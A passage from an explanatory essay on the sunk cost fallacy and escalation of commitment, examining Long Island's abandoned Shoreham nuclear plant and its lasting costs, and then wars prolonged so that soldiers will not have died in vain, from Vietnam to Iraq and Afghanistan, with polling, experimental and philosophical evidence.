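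For Long Island as a whole, the $3 billion was a sunk cost, and the commission could only decide how customers and shareholders would split it. But LILCO could still recover half of it by opening Shoreham, so it faced an exit cost of $1.5 billion if it stopped. The company would have done better to open the plant even if running it then lost $1 billion.

Abandonment also threatened LILCO's survival. Most analysts thought the company could absorb the disallowance, but one report warned that it alone might bankrupt LILCO. Writing off much of the other $3 billion as well could easily have bankrupted it. A company facing bankruptcy has a further reason to gamble, because its lenders would bear much of any additional loss.

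Cost-recovery rules make it hard to detect the sunk cost fallacy in utilities' behaviour. A manager who wrongly honoured past spending and one who correctly expected to be repaid for it would both keep building. In *Throwing good money after bad*, De Bondt and Makhija (1988) examined whether sunk costs influenced investment in nuclear plants. Comparing many utilities avoids relying on one badly run company, but most American utilities recovered their costs under similar rules. To tell the two managers apart, a study would need utilities that had spent similar amounts but stood to recover different shares after cancelling.

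### The low-power test

In the summer of 1985 LILCO ran the reactor at up to 5% of capacity under a limited federal licence. Even this contaminated the fuel and parts of the plant with radioactivity, so LILCO could no longer abandon the plant as an unused building. Officials told the Comptroller that management had thought a full licence was probable and that further delay would only add to the cost.

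The test made the plant more expensive to abandon. Decommissioning eventually cost $181.5 million and disposing of the fuel another $115 million, or about $300 million in all. If opening the plant was worth $1.5 billion more to LILCO than abandoning it, the test was financially worthwhile for the company as long as it raised the chance of opening by at least 20 percentage points. If LILCO expected to recover nothing after abandonment, 10 points would have been enough. Nobody knows whether the test helped that much. Customers ended up paying for the clean-up, so the test cost LILCO much less than $300 million.

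### The settlements of 1988 and 1989

Public opinion hardened against Shoreham after the test. Hurricane Gloria caused widespread power cuts in September 1985, and customers were angry at how LILCO handled them. The Chernobyl disaster followed in April 1986. That July the state legislature created the Long Island Power Authority (LIPA), with the power to close Shoreham and take over LILCO, by compulsory purchase if necessary. In spring 1988 LIPA offered $8.75, then $10, then $12 a share for LILCO. The company's board rejected all three offers.

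New York was also losing its power to block the plant. LILCO's plan for an evacuation had passed a federal test in 1986 even though local officials stayed out of it, and in October 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission dropped its requirement that state and local governments take part. The state therefore risked seeing Shoreham open, while LILCO risked a takeover even if it won its licence.

LILCO and the state reached a first agreement in 1988. LILCO would give up the plant for $1, pay more than $400 million to decommission it, and receive rate rises of 5% in each of the next three years. Governor Mario Cuomo said the state had "gotten everything we wanted", according to the Los Angeles Times article *N.Y. A-Plant Is Abandoned Before Opening*. They agreed the final version in February 1989. *Shoreham Nuclear Power Plant*, an article in an energy law journal, describes it as New York's response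 to its failure to block the federal licence.

LILCO received far more from the settlement than the $1 sale price. The settlement was meant to restore the company's credit rating, and it turned $4.2 billion of Shoreham's cost into a "regulatory asset", which LILCO could collect from customers over 40 years. The commission allowed rate rises of 5.4% in February 1989, 5% that December and 5% a year later, followed by three of about 4% each. Together they raised rates by about 31% in less than five years.

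In April 1989 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission granted Shoreham a full operating licence. LILCO had been right in 1985 to think it could get one, but by then it had agreed never to use it. Workers dismantled the reactor between 1992 and 1994, and the commission ended the licence in May 1995.

### Who paid, and what remains in 2026

LILCO's shareholders absorbed the disallowed $1.4 billion, although it brought a tax deduction of more than $780 million. They also went five years without dividends, which LILCO valued at about $1 billion.

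Customers bore most of the cost. Shoreham added $424 to the average household's electricity bills in 1994, or 32% of the total, and $3,735 to the average business's. LILCO's rates that summer were the highest in the country, at 18 cents per kilowatt-hour against a national average of 9.3 cents. At the end of the year customers still owed $3.5 billion of the regulatory asset.

The Long Island Power Authority (LIPA) took over LILCO's electricity network in 1998, taking on about $8 billion of debt. Newsday reported that this included refinancing $3.2 billion of older LILCO debt, most of it tied to Shoreham. LIPA's *Basic Financial Statements and Required Supplementary Information* (2026) showed $98 million from the purchase still to be written off at the end of 2025, on a schedule ending in October 2026. That balance covers the whole takeover, and LIPA has since borrowed for other purposes,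 so it is only a rough guide to the remaining Shoreham debt.

A second balance, of $197 million, comes directly from the plant. Local governments had overassessed Shoreham for property tax, and the Long Island Power Authority (LIPA) settled the dispute in 2000 by borrowing to give customers $458 million in rebates and credits. Suffolk customers have been repaying that money through a surcharge since 2003. LIPA's *Statement of Shoreham Property Tax (SPT) Settlement Factors (Surcharge Factors)* (2025) set the 2026 surcharge at 2.2248%, to raise about $51.3 million. The surcharge comes to just under $5 on the average monthly bill of $221 that Harrington (2026) reported in *LIPA's 2027 budget*. Customers will still owe about $143 million after 2026.

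### Shoreham and theories of escalation

Ross and Staw chose Shoreham because almost all earlier research on escalation was about individuals rather than organisations. They concluded that the case supported their stage model, in which social and structural causes dominate late in a project. The history fits the model fairly well. LILCO began with an attractive forecast and ignored a warning in 1968, and by 1985 its survival depended on the plant.

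But the rule for recovering costs applied from the first day of the project, and the incentive it created grew as LILCO spent more. This incentive produces the order that the model predicts even if managers feel no need to justify themselves. A single case, interpreted by the people who devised the model, cannot rule out this simpler explanation.

Ross and Staw also used the case to develop a theory of exit, meaning how an escalation episode ends. The Shoreham settlement let LILCO collect most of the money without opening the reactor, so the company did not have to decide that the plant had been a mistake. It shifted much of the cost of exit from LILCO to its customers through higher rates. LILCO officials said Shoreham also led to a major management shake-up, and new managers may find it easier to give up a project they did not start. The rate rises are still the more convincing explanation,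 because without them even new managers would have faced ruin.

A later review, *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues, 2012), combined the results of earlier studies to compare the many proposed causes of escalation and the theories behind them. It could include only causes that researchers had measured, and experiments on individuals rarely involve a regulator or the threat of bankruptcy.

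The same group's 2018 review, *Putting Escalation of Commitment in Context*, looked at causes on several levels, in settings that included government agencies, expeditions on Mount Everest and an English hospital that kept up unsafe practices for more than a decade. Sleesman wrote that positivity was a factor in all of them. Optimism helps to explain LILCO's decisions in the 1960s, but less so its persistence in the 1980s, when its forecast about the licence proved correct and its finances gave it good reason to hold on.

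*When it comes to decisions, breaking up is hard to do* (2018), an article about the review, advises managers to choose between continuing and a specific alternative, rather than between continuing and quitting. Long Island had such an alternative in 1985, when the Environmental Defense Fund had a plan for imported power and conservation. The plan would have replaced Shoreham's electricity, but LILCO would still have needed a way to recover the $3 billion.

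## Wars continued so that soldiers will not have died in vain, from Vietnam to Afghanistan

Soldiers' deaths are sunk costs in the strictest sense because they cannot be reversed, whereas LILCO could hope to recover much of what it had spent at Shoreham. Politicians still cite these deaths as a reason to keep fighting, so that the soldiers will not have died in vain, and critics often treat that appeal as the deadliest form of the sunk cost fallacy.

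### George Ball's warning about Vietnam

By the summer of 1965 the government of South Vietnam was losing its war against communist guerrillas, and President Lyndon Johnson had to decide whether to commit large numbers of American troops. Most of his advisers were in favour, but George Ball, the Under Secretary of State, wanted a compromise settlement. On 1 July, Ball (1965) warned in *A Compromise Solution For South Vietnam* that nobody could guarantee victory, however many troops Johnson sent.

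Ball argued that Washington could still accept less than it wanted while Americans only advised and assisted the South Vietnamese. Large casualties would begin "a well-nigh irreversible process", because the United States could not then stop short of complete success without national humiliation. He thought humiliation was more likely than success, even after "terrible costs".

Ball predicted that casualties would make withdrawal more humiliating, which raises the exit cost, E, in the formula V − C > −E. He did not say that officials would treat the deaths themselves as a reason to continue. A president could ignore sunk costs completely and still end up trapped. Ball also thought that officials greatly exaggerated the harm a compromise would do in 1965, when the damage to American credibility and prestige would still be limited.

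Other officials gave credibility far more weight. In a March draft reproduced in LibreTexts' *Proposed Course of Action re Vietnam* (1965), John McNaughton, an assistant secretary of defence, had called the situation "bad and deteriorating". He noted that the administration had already rejected all three possible remedies, including a negotiated exit. In a plan of the same date, he assigned 70% of American aims to avoiding a humiliating defeat and 10% to a better life for the South Vietnamese. In *Robert S. McNamara's Advice to President Johnson in 1965*, Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, considered cutting losses and withdrawing but recommended a larger war. He predicted that the public would support it even though casualties would rise.

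Domestic politics mattered too, though mainly to the pace of the build-up. *Casualties, Public Opinion, and Presidential Policy During the Vietnam War* (Lorell and Kelley, 1985) drew on interviews with 13 former officials, including Ball and McNamara. The officials recalled that Johnson wanted to protect his Great Society social programmes, which were still before Congress, and to avoid provoking the right into demanding a bigger war. Fear of China's reaction restrained him more than either. Johnson's advisers discussed casualties, but the prospect of losing public support over them had little or no influence on the build-up. They thought the public was firmly behind the war and expected far fewer deaths than there were. The officials were recalling these events 17 years later, and most of them had been wrong about the war.

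Past losses explain little about the decision of 1965, since few Americans had died by then. They could have mattered more later, when supporters of the war argued that leaving would devalue the lives already lost. But the deaths also turned people against the war. By 1967 civilian officials in the Defense Department increasingly saw casualties as one of the main reasons for falling support. Ball had also predicted, from the experience of Korea, that casualties would reduce support. After the communists' Tet offensive in early 1968, this helped push Johnson to limit the war and seek negotiations. Casualties made defeat more humiliating and the war harder to sustain. American troops did not leave until 1973.

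### Iraq, and how presidents treated past losses

President George W. Bush openly cited the war dead as a reason to stay in Iraq. At a news conference on 13 April 2004, a year after the invasion, a reporter asked whether the war would have been worth it if he lost his job over it. Bush (2004), in *The President's News Conference*, replied that it was very important "to never allow our youngsters to die in vain". He said that he had made that pledge to their parents and that withdrawing from Iraq "would be just that".

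Taken alone, the answer fits the definition of the sunk cost fallacy, but Bush had opened the same news conference with reasons that concerned the future. If America failed, he said, its friends in Iraq would face prison and murder, and its enemies would use the victory to recruit a new generation of killers. Anyone who accepted those forecasts had a reason to stay regardless of how many soldiers had already died. The transcript shows that Bush used the argument about the dead in public, but it is poor evidence that this argument determined his policy. He used it again in July 2006, when, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The ‘sunk-cost fallacy’*, he promised not to let the sacrifice of 2,527 troops be in vain "by pulling out before the job is done".

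Past losses have not always kept presidents in a war. Groves (2019), in *Presidents Fighting the Last War*, compared four decisions presidents made after heavy losses. Ronald Reagan pulled out of Lebanon in 1984, after a bombing in Beirut killed 241 American servicemen, and Bill Clinton decided to leave Somalia in 1993. George W. Bush sent more troops to Iraq in 2007, and Barack Obama sent more to Afghanistan in 2009. Groves argues that before 2001 presidents most wanted to avoid another Vietnam, and had learned from that war to disregard sunk costs. After 2001 they most wanted to avoid another 11 September, so leaving seemed more dangerous than staying.

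Four cases are too few to settle this. By September 2006 Iraq had cost more than 2,600 American lives, over ten times as many as the Beirut bombing, so a theory that larger losses make presidents less willing to withdraw would also predict that Bush would stay. Obama is a better example for Groves. Salon's *Why body bags prompt support for war* reports that as a senator in 2007 he compared the Bush administration to a gambler who keeps betting because there is already so much in the pot. Although he understood the fallacy, he escalated a war two years later.

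Leaders may also persist to protect their standing. *Losing Face and Sinking Costs* describes an experiment in which senior political and military leaders, and a matched group of other people, played an investment game with real money and a story about war and peace. Fear of losing status made people put more money into failing investments, although a sense of power reduced the effect. The public may reward persistence too. In experiments with 2,754 American adults, Umphres (2020) found that people rated decision makers as more competent, warm and confident if they escalated after an earlier investment. Without an earlier investment, the ratings were reversed. A president who wants to look competent could therefore have a reason to honour sunk costs, even if the policy is bad.

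### Do casualties make the public want to fight on?

Polls from past wars mostly suggest that casualties reduce support for a war rather than increase it. The political scientist John Mueller found that support for the wars in Korea and Vietnam fell by about 15 percentage points with each tenfold rise in American casualties. Lorell and Kelley concluded that casualties were probably the biggest cause of the decline. In *Framing the Exit*, Silverman and Fealing (2025) analysed 234 poll questions from 1946 to 2021 and found that support for withdrawal rose as casualties accumulated. But casualties accumulate as a war gets longer and its disappointments mount, and polls cannot easily separate their effects. Researchers have therefore turned to experiments.

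John Paul Schott, Laura Scherer and Alan Lambert ran the best-known experiment to find a sunk cost effect. They tested about 85 students on the Iraq War in 2007 and about 85 more on Afghanistan in 2009, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Death tolls spur pro-war stance, study finds*. Half the students first considered problems about waste, such as whether to finish an expensive lobster dinner they were not enjoying. Another problem, described in Scientific American's *How a War Protest Can Increase Support for the War*, was whether to keep playing at an expensive tennis club with a painful elbow. The other half considered similar problems with no past investment at stake. Each student then read an article about either war casualties or the weather and answered 25 questions about the war. Students who had thought about waste and then read about casualties were significantly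 more favourable to the war.

Each experiment had four groups of only about 21 students each. With groups that small, the difference between two groups must be nearly 0.9 standard deviations to have an 80% chance of being statistically significant. That is a very large effect for a few puzzles and an article to produce. Many other priming effects of this kind have failed to replicate, so the result should be tested on more students.

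In September 2006, William Boettcher and Michael Cobb tested the "die in vain" argument in a nationally representative survey of more than 1,300 Americans, as reported in NC State's *Lessons for Obama in Study of Bush Efforts to ‘Frame’ Iraq War* (2009). Some respondents read that "some people" wanted to finish the job in Iraq out of respect for the dead, so that they "did not die in vain". Boettcher and Cobb then asked how many more casualties and how much more spending respondents would tolerate. The argument significantly raised tolerance for both among people who thought the invasion had been right, but significantly lowered it among those who thought America should have stayed out. The effects were inconsistent when the researchers attributed the argument to particular sources, so it may not work the same way in a president's speech.

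*It's only money*, a later study by Miller and Barber, found no sunk cost effect. They asked Americans in two online samples about an imaginary military intervention in which either lives or money had already been lost. To make the losses comparable, they valued each life at an official figure of $7.4 million, according to Peace Science Digest's *The true cost of human life and why it matters*. People wanted to cut their losses when money had been lost, but lost lives did not affect their support. The results were the same whether the losses were as high as in Iraq or as low as in Somalia.

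Peace Science Digest suggests that the public has become desensitised to death. But an average of zero can also result from opposite reactions cancelling out, like those Boettcher and Cobb found among supporters and opponents of the Iraq War. People also have no earlier opinion of an imaginary war to defend, so self-justification plays no part. Unlike Schott and colleagues, Miller and Barber did not first remind their respondents about waste.

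How the soldiers died may matter as well. Dafoe, Hatz and Zhang (2019), in *Coercion and Provocation*, asked Americans about a confrontation between American and Chinese military aircraft over the East China Sea. Reading about an attack on the American military raised the share willing to use force to back American claims from 40% to 64%. An American pilot's death in a collision with a Chinese aircraft also made people prefer stronger action, but a death in a storm on a routine patrol did not. If people had a general wish to recover past losses, both deaths should have had this effect. People also thought it more important to ensure that the pilot had not died in vain if he died in the attack or the collision than if he died in the storm. People who use that phrase may therefore be expressing anger or a sense of honour more than a belief about investment.

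These explanations are compatible and could together account for most of the disagreement. Reminders of the dead probably strengthen support among people who already back a war, especially if an enemy did the killing, while the growing number of deaths gradually reduces support.

Canada's war in the Afghan province of Kandahar seems to show both effects. *Implications of the sunk cost effect and regional proximity for public support* (Veilleux-Lepage, 2013) compared 33 national polls from 2006 to 2011 with the number of Canadian soldiers who had died in the 30 days before each poll. Each death of a soldier from another part of the country was associated with about 0.7 percentage points more support in Ontario and 2.3 points more in Saskatchewan and Manitoba. This association disappeared over longer periods, and support for the mission fell overall. Veilleux-Lepage attributes the short-term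 rise to sunk costs. However, the analysis did not control for the general decline in support, so the same pattern would appear if more soldiers died in the earlier years, when the mission was more popular. The polls also came from two firms that worded their questions differently.

Evidence from elections is also mixed. In Canada, the Conservatives supported the Afghan mission more strongly than their rivals, and their candidates did better in districts that had lost soldiers. Musgrave's *Iraq Casualties and GOP Vote Share* reviews studies that found American Republicans lost votes because of deaths in Iraq.

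Beliefs about the future may matter more than any of this. Christopher Gelpi, Peter Feaver and Jason Reifler argued that the number of casualties Americans will accept depends mainly on whether they expect the war to succeed. Scholars debated this thesis in *Casualties, Polls, and the Iraq War*. If they are right, deaths reduce support partly by making victory look less likely, which is a sensible reason to change one's mind. Silverman and Fealing found that the prospect of an enemy victory also matters. In 2023 they asked 1,501 Americans about the 2021 withdrawal from Afghanistan. With neutral wording, 67% supported leaving, but 51% did when the question added that leaving would "let the Taliban win". The drop was similar across political groups. Warning of an enemy victory may therefore persuade a wider range of people to stay in a war than invoking the dead, which made opponents of the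 Iraq War more opposed to it.

### Can later fighting redeem earlier deaths?

The *Los Angeles Times* article made the usual case against continuing a war so that soldiers will not have died in vain. Nothing the government does next can bring the dead back, so it should consider only what the war can still achieve and what more would be lost. On this view, the best way to honour dead soldiers is to refuse to risk more lives without a good enough prospect of success.

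In *Sunk Costs, Rationality, and Acting for the Sake of the Past*, the philosopher Thomas Kelly (2004) replied that later acts can change the meaning of past sacrifices. Suppose soldiers die capturing a bridge so that refugees can cross it. Their deaths help to save the refugees only if the army holds the bridge until the refugees have crossed. Someone who wants to hold it so that the deaths achieve something is trying to bring about a future result, so the reasoning is not the sunk cost fallacy as defined here.

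In the bridge example, though, the refugees are reason enough to stay. Redeeming the dead only changes the decision if the aim alone would not justify the further losses. Suppose 9,000 soldiers have died for an aim worth 4,000 lives, and achieving it would take 5,000 more. If the government considers only the future, it should stop. If success is certain, redeeming the dead would have to be worth at least 1,000 lives to justify continuing. With a 50% chance of success, it would have to be worth at least 6,000, or two-thirds of a life for each soldier already dead, since half of 4,000 plus half of 6,000 equals the 5,000 further deaths. Failure would also leave 14,000 soldiers who had died in vain instead of 9,000.

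Victory also cannot justify the earlier deaths if the war's aim was wrong. The dead might not have wanted others to die for their memory, and the soldiers asked to do so may not agree to it. Experiments also give reason to distrust the feeling that past sacrifice makes it right to go on. *Wronging past rights* (Meyers, Białek and colleagues, 2019) found, in experiments with 1,592 people, that participants were more willing to continue a futile and immoral action when they had already sunk costs into it. Kelly is probably right that caring about past sacrifices can be rational, but this could justify new deaths only if the aim is good, success is likely and the arguments for and against continuing are already nearly balanced. Vietnam in 1965 would have failed this test on Ball's estimate, because he thought success less likely than humiliation.

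### When ignoring the dead prolongs a war

Ignoring past losses can favour continuing a war. Philosophers of war generally hold that a war must be proportionate, meaning that its harm must not be excessive for what it achieves. Jeff McMahan, in *Proportionality and Time* (2015), and Darrel Moellendorf, in *Two Doctrines of Jus ex Bello* (2015), ask how this applies to a war that has already done more harm than anyone expected. Suppose a government judges its aim worth 10,000 lives, has lost 9,000, and now learns that winning will take another 5,000.

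If only future deaths count, the government may continue the war, because 5,000 more people would die for a goal worth 10,000 lives. If past deaths count too, it must stop, because the total would be 14,000.

The case for weighing only future losses and gains is that it gives the better result. Continuing leaves 14,000 dead but achieves an aim worth 10,000 lives, a net loss of 4,000, whereas stopping leaves 9,000 dead and nothing gained. It would also be strange to set a strict limit on total deaths, because once 10,000 people had died, the limit would forbid even one more death that might secure everything the others had died for.

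But a government that looks only ahead has no limit on its total losses. Suppose the generals ask for 5,000 lives, lose them without winning, and ask for 5,000 more. The government can approve each request by the same reasoning, and after four rounds 29,000 people have died for an aim worth 10,000 lives. Its mistake is believing the forecast every time. It can ignore past losses and still learn from past forecasts. Once it thinks the next 5,000 deaths have less than a 50% chance of bringing victory, the expected gain is below 5,000 lives, so it should stop even if it looks only ahead.

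This helps make sense of a further claim in the *Los Angeles Times* article, that standards for risking more lives should become stricter as casualties mount. If past losses were irrelevant, the standard would stay the same. A stricter standard makes sense if mounting casualties are evidence that the people asking for more troops have been too optimistic. A fixed limit on total deaths is a cruder protection against the same optimism. It would sometimes end a war just short of success, but it does not rely on leaders to admit that their forecasts were wrong.
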